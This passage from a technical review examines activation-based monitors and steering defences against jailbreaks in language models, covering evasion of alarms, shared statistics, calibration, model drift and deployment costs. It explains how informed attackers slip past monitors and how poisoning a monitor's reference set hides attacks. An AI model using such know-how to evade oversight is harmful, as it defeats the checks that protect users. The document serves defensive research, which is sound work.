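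The signs in this argument are inconsistent. The refusal direction is defined as pointing from harmless prompts to harmful ones, so weakening refusal moves a state towards the harmless prompts along that direction, and the two goals should agree there. The paper's plots contradict the definition by showing harmless prompts scoring higher, and this mismatch may be the source of the supposed conflict. If the argument were right, it would be a strong reason to trust RTV, because a better attack couldn't remove the conflict.

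The printed formula for the informed test also seems to work partly against the test's stated aim. If the experiments followed the formula exactly, the test was weaker than intended, and the 7% makes the defence look stronger than it is.

In the two informed tests, every prompt that evaded the alarm also produced a jailbreak. The paper takes this to mean that evasion is the hard part. Evasion was rare, but this pattern doesn't show that evading the alarm conflicts with weakening refusal. About 95% of the 200 prompts weakened refusal, and about 11 evaded RTV. If the two outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 57% chance (0.95¹¹) that all 11 were jailbreaks.

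A more plausible conflict is between hiding a harmful request from a monitor and getting the model to answer it, because the model has to represent the request in some form to answer it. The prompts that beat JBShield looked intermediate at layer 18, but by layer 32 their activations had moved towards those of plain harmful prompts, as if later layers had recovered what the request was about. Bailey and colleagues provide some independent support. When they hid the writing of SQL, a database language, from monitors at more layers, the model's code was correct less often. Performance may drop much less for harmful requests that are easy to answer.

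It is also unclear how much RTV gains from checking several layers. Layer 18 alone caught 160 of the 164 prompts, and going from three layers to five brought no improvement. Extra layers might matter more against attackers who know about RTV, but the tests with such attackers didn't compare versions with fewer layers. RTV seems a promising design, but its resistance to informed attack is still unknown.

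### What sharing adds

Two defences help most when they fail on different prompts. If steering and an alarm each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, and 10% when they miss the same attacks. Sharing statistics pushes the rate towards 10%, because both defences then tend to miss the same attacks.

JBShield's results fit this pattern. On standard jailbreaks of Llama-3-8B, steering reduced attack success from 49% to almost zero. Against prompts that had evaded detection, it reduced success from 53.4% to 30.7%. Some of the difference must arise because these prompts are stronger in general, and nobody has repeated the test with separate steering vectors.

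Linking steering to detection makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues describe steering as running only after the detector flags a prompt, so a missed prompt would get no steering. *Revisiting JBShield* describes a separate trigger for each steering step, so the system would still have subtracted the jailbreak vector, which may be why steering helped as much as it did.

Mistakes in the reference set also affect both steering and monitoring. Suppose good states have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, bad states lie at 10, and 5% of the reference examples are undetected bad states. The estimated mean becomes 0.5 and the variance 5.75. A bad state is now only about 4 standard deviations from the mean instead of 10, so the monitor is less likely to flag it. A steering method that stops at 2.45 standard deviations would now allow states as far out as 6.4. With separate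 reference sets, the same mistake would damage one function and leave the other as a check on it.

A leak has a similar effect, because someone who obtains the shared mean and covariance learns both which states won't trigger the alarm and where steering will push a state.

Even without mistakes or leaks, adjusting one function can weaken the other. Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on 850 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. It wrongly flagged about 81% of them on two of the five models, and between 3% and 9% on the other three. A developer could raise the thresholds to avoid these false alarms, but would then withhold steering from some real jailbreaks. Adding unfamiliar but harmless conversations to a shared reference set reduces false alarms, but it also moves the steering target.

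RTV would have a similar problem if a developer also steered along the refusal directions it uses. Suppose the model refuses too many harmless requests, so the developer steers it to refuse less. The model may then answer some plain harmful prompts, which RTV still counts as normal because it relies on the model to refuse them.

If a developer chooses the settings for steering into a region by counting alarms on the resulting conversations, that selects for low scores, much as training against the alarm does. Reading the state before steering doesn't prevent this.

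### The case for separate statistics

Sharing also has advantages. One set of examples is easier to collect and check than two, and a single update for a new kind of attack can repair both steering and monitoring. JBShield needs only 30 examples for such an update. Steering only when the monitor raises an alarm also limits the effect on ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues found that this approach lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than 2%.

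Saving computation is a weaker reason to share statistics. A second covariance matrix would add only about 0.2% to the size of an eight-billion-parameter model, and a similar share to the computation per token. RTV's 15 similarities take much less computation. The main work in building a separate alarm is collecting good reference examples, which a developer usually has to do anyway.

However, using separate statistics does not guarantee independent failures. Bailey and colleagues found that different monitors reading the same activations often failed together. A separate monitor is therefore more valuable if it uses other information, such as the text of the reply. Keenan and colleagues found that models trained to evade one design of monitor mostly failed to evade other designs, though the researchers doubt that this would hold for a model that learned to evade monitors naturally.

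The second check also has to run independently of the first. When the distance scores in *TrajGuard* raise an alarm, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether to stop the reply. The system blocked an average of 95% of attacks across 12 published jailbreak methods, with false positives below 1.5%. But because the language model runs only after an alarm, it can cancel false alarms but can't catch attacks that the distance scores miss. In the experiments, it was also the same model that the system was protecting.

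Secrecy can help if the alarm depends on something that outsiders can't reconstruct. Hiding a mean and covariance gives little protection when the model's weights are public, because anyone can estimate similar ones from ordinary prompts. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) use a secret random direction instead. They fine-tune the model so that its activations point along this direction when a reply breaks the rules and the opposite way when it doesn't. The alarm then measures how similar the activations are to the secret direction.

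At a 1% false positive rate, informed attacks got past each of the other monitors tested (two text classifiers and a probe) at least 79% of the time. The secret direction cut this rate by more than half. The comparison did not include a distance score. The method still missed between 34% and 68% of harmful replies to standard jailbreaks. It also needs labelled examples of harm, so it lacks the main advantage of a distance alarm, which is that it works without them.

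Developers can also train the model to be easier to monitor. When Bailey and colleagues tried this with a probe, a successful attack took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, up from about 10 minutes. The attack still worked, but less often. The delay could matter if the developer is also watching for repeated attempts.

Sharing the statistics saves little and doesn't seem worth the extra risk for a system that strangers can use. A developer could still use the shared score as a first warning that takes little compute, provided that another alarm, with its own examples and threshold, isn't used in steering or training. Deliberate attacks matter less for an internal tool with trusted users, but errors in the reference set and training that favours low scores are still problems.

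## What live use demands of such an alarm

At least two AI companies have used a model's activations to monitor live conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the user's input, and the findings informed the probes Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. A linear probe checked every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and sent suspicious ones to a language model trained as a classifier. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, the cyberattack safeguards of Claude Opus 5 (July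 2026) have the same two stages.

All three accounts describe trained probes, not covariance scores. AdaptiveGuard, a research system discussed below, uses a Mahalanobis distance, but its developers tested it only on stored prompts. A company may already use a covariance score without having disclosed it. Any such score would face the same practical problems as the probes.

### Eighty true alarms among a hundred thousand

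Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are bad. An alarm that catches 80% of bad requests and has a 1% false positive rate flags 80 bad requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 1,250 flagged requests is bad. At five minutes per request, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to check them all.

Catching every bad request would add only 20 true alarms, so lowering the false positive rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to 80 in 10 million, or 0.0008%. The benchmarks described earlier mostly used thresholds of 1% or 5%, so we can learn little from them about how a distance score performs at such a low rate.

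### From tokens to conversations

A monitor that scores every token of a 500-token reply can raise a false alarm at any token. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per token and the tokens are independent, the monitor flags about 99.3% of clean replies (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Limiting false alarms to 1% of clean replies would require a rate of about 0.002% per token.

Real tokens are correlated because each activation depends on the text before it, and neighbouring tokens share a topic, language and style. If one token of a Swahili reply looks unusual, hundreds of others probably do too. If the 500 tokens behaved like 20 independent blocks, the monitor would flag about 18% of clean replies. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the false-alarm rate for single scores does not determine the rate for a whole task. Here, the rate per reply could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending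 on how the false alarms cluster. Because tokens are correlated, a hundred alarms in one reply may also be little more informative than one.

Developers therefore pool the token scores into a single score. Kramár and colleagues found that the choice of pooling matters a great deal for long inputs. Their long prompts consisted mostly of computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

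| Pooling method | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

Averaging the scores over the whole prompt hides a short harmful passage. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. The third method is a compromise that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It worked well even though the researchers trained the probe only on short prompts. The three probes also differ in other ways, so how they combine scores may not explain the whole difference in their results.

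Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Smoothing removes isolated spikes, but it doesn't help when a whole conversation looks unusual, which is probably the more common cause of false alarms for a distance score.

### Setting a threshold on whole conversations

The most direct way to control the rate per conversation is to calibrate on conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use safe examples that played no part in building the monitor. For a distance score, a developer would record the highest pooled score in each of n safe conversations, then choose the lowest threshold for which

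(n/(n + 1)) × (share flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable false positive rate. With 1,000 safe conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. The method needs no assumption about how tokens are correlated, because it counts each conversation once.

This keeps the false positive rate below the limit on average, although an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that is too low. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident of staying below a limit of 5%. The same formula gives 299 for 1% and about 374,000 for 0.0008%. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to equal the highest score in the sample, which may be too high to catch much.

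Calibration also can't make a weak score informative. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed about 30% false alarms on mathematical solutions, a separate verifier model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. A score based on the original model's own token probabilities caught only about half.

The guarantees hold only if live traffic resembles the calibration data. Gao tested this on an agent that read tool results containing hidden malicious instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20% of cases on new tasks. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but with its threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases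 that included an unsafe attempt.

### When the traffic or the model changes

A monitor's false positive rate can rise because traffic changes, even if the model stays the same. Feng and colleagues' combined monitor flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations. If such conversations grew from almost none to 1% of a service's traffic, a 1% false positive rate would roughly double.

A developer can detect this kind of drift without labels by tracking the share of traffic the alarm flags. Since almost all requests are harmless, a jump in that share from 1% to 2% usually means the traffic or the model has changed, though it could also be a large attack. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists tracking drift among the purposes of monitoring deployed AI, but describes best practices and validated methods as "nascent".

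Changing the model is a more serious problem. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, then changed the models but not the probes. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, reduced the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

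The information usually remained in the activations after fine-tuning, but its direction had changed. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a case counted as repaired if the map recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

Duan didn't test covariance scores, which may be more sensitive because they add up changes in every direction. Suppose fine-tuning shifts Gaussian activations by a fifth of a standard deviation in each of 4,096 directions. A probe that reads one of those directions and had a 1% false positive rate before fine-tuning would flag about 1.7% of harmless states afterward. A Mahalanobis alarm with the same initial rate would flag about 30%, because the small shifts add roughly 164 to the average squared distance.

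The distance score is easier to refit because it needs no labelled failures. A developer should also regenerate the model's replies, which may have changed, and set a new threshold on separate conversations. Changing the steering requires the same work if the alarm reads a layer after the steered one. If the alarm and the steering share the same statistics, the developer must also retest the steering after each refit.

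### Learning from flagged inputs

Some monitors update themselves during use. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The system uses GPT-2's activations and a shared covariance matrix to measure a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one. If both distances are above a threshold, it treats the prompt as a new kind of jailbreak and trains the guard model to label it unsafe.

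In tests with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts, the distance score caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. That works out to about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although the threshold, the 99th percentile of distances in the training data, was meant to give a rate of 1%. The test was fairly easy, because the ordinary prompts were short natural-language requests and many of the jailbreaks used ciphers, code or long role-play instructions.

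The guard model took a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new kind of jailbreak, and its performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed. But Yang, Fu and colleagues used only correctly flagged jailbreaks for these updates. In live use, if one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 97% of the flagged prompts would be harmless at the rates above, so the system would mostly learn to block harmless users, perhaps just as quickly. The updates also change the activations that the distance depends on, and the researchers don't describe refitting the mean and covariance afterwards.

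The opposite mistake is to treat bad inputs as normal when fitting the alarm. A developer who adds dismissed alarms to the reference set, or refits on everything the alarm accepted, may include some attacks. In many dimensions, a small share of attacks in the reference set is enough to hide the rest. Suppose 1% of the reference examples are attacks that all shift the activations in the same way. The shift creates a large variance in its direction, so after refitting, even an extreme shift can add at most about 99 to an attack's squared distance. In 4,096 dimensions, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 214 above the average squared distance. The alarm would therefore miss roughly nine in ten of these attacks.

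Refitting on a random sample of all traffic makes this harder, because an attacker would have to supply 1% of that traffic. The danger is greater when a developer adds unusual conversations to reduce false alarms, since attacks may be common among them. The developer can check these conversations before adding them. After each refit, the developer can also test the alarm on a fixed set of known attacks and restore the previous statistics if it catches fewer than before.

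### What the score costs to run

A full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 67 MB per layer in 32-bit numbers. Scoring a token at one layer requires one matrix-vector product, or about 34 million multiplications and additions. Monitoring 32 layers would take about 2.1 GB of memory and 1.1 billion operations per token.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, and that a separate four-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. A one-layer distance score therefore needs about 90 times as many operations as the probe and 1/240 as many as the small model. Scoring only some tokens, or projecting activations onto fewer directions, would reduce the computation further. Gao detected no delay from copying activations out of a seven-billion-parameter model when it processed one request at a time,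 and measured a delay of 0.067% when it processed eight.

Checking false alarms can take more compute than calculating the score itself. If a distance alarm sends 1% of traffic to the four-billion-parameter model, the second check adds an average of 80 million operations per token, more than twice as many as the score requires.

### What an alarm should trigger

The acceptable false positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Take the earlier example, in which the alarm catches 80 bad requests among 10 million. Suppose that preventing the harm from one of them is worth wrongly stopping 100 harmless replies, and that each response to an alarm prevents the harm equally well. The table gives the break-even rates, using invented costs for each false alarm:

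| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Break-even false positive rate | False alarms per 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to an automatic second check | 0.01 | 8% | 800,000 |
| Steer the reply | 0.1 | 0.8% | 80,000 |
| Stop the reply | 1 | 0.08% | 8,000 |

Logging is the least disruptive response because it leaves the reply unchanged. It doesn't prevent immediate harm, but it helps developers find new kinds of failure. They can log several percent of traffic, if privacy rules allow it, and have people read only a sample.

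Many false alarms are also tolerable if a second check reviews them. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the whole system flagged only 0.05% of requests for refusal. They report that an earlier system's 0.38% refusal rate had limited its practical use. In the example with 10 million requests, suppose a second check confirms 95% of the bad requests it receives and wrongly confirms 0.5% of the harmless ones. That would leave 76 true alarms and about 500 false ones.

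Probe systems can save money by checking only uncertain cases. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low, and send the rest, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave slightly fewer weighted errors than using Flash on everything, although the margins of error were wide. A very high distance score can't be accepted in the same way. It may only mean that the language or format is unfamiliar, so every distance alarm should get a second check before the system blocks a request.

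**Steering after an alarm** changes the reply, so false alarms reduce its quality but don't necessarily prevent an answer. The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how strong the correction is. A distance score is a poor trigger for strong steering, because the steering vector may not work as expected on unfamiliar states. A developer could instead turn steering off for the most unusual prompts, as *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* does.

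A company can also switch to another model for one reply. According to The Hacker News (2026), when a safety classifier flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, so the company can accept more false alarms than if it refused flagged requests.

Stopping the model requires the strictest threshold. When Kramár and colleagues set theirs, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, but gave much less weight to false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. An alarm also has to go off early enough to be useful. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematics, the monitor typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. If an agent can send money or delete files, the system has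 to hold each risky action until the score and any second check are complete.
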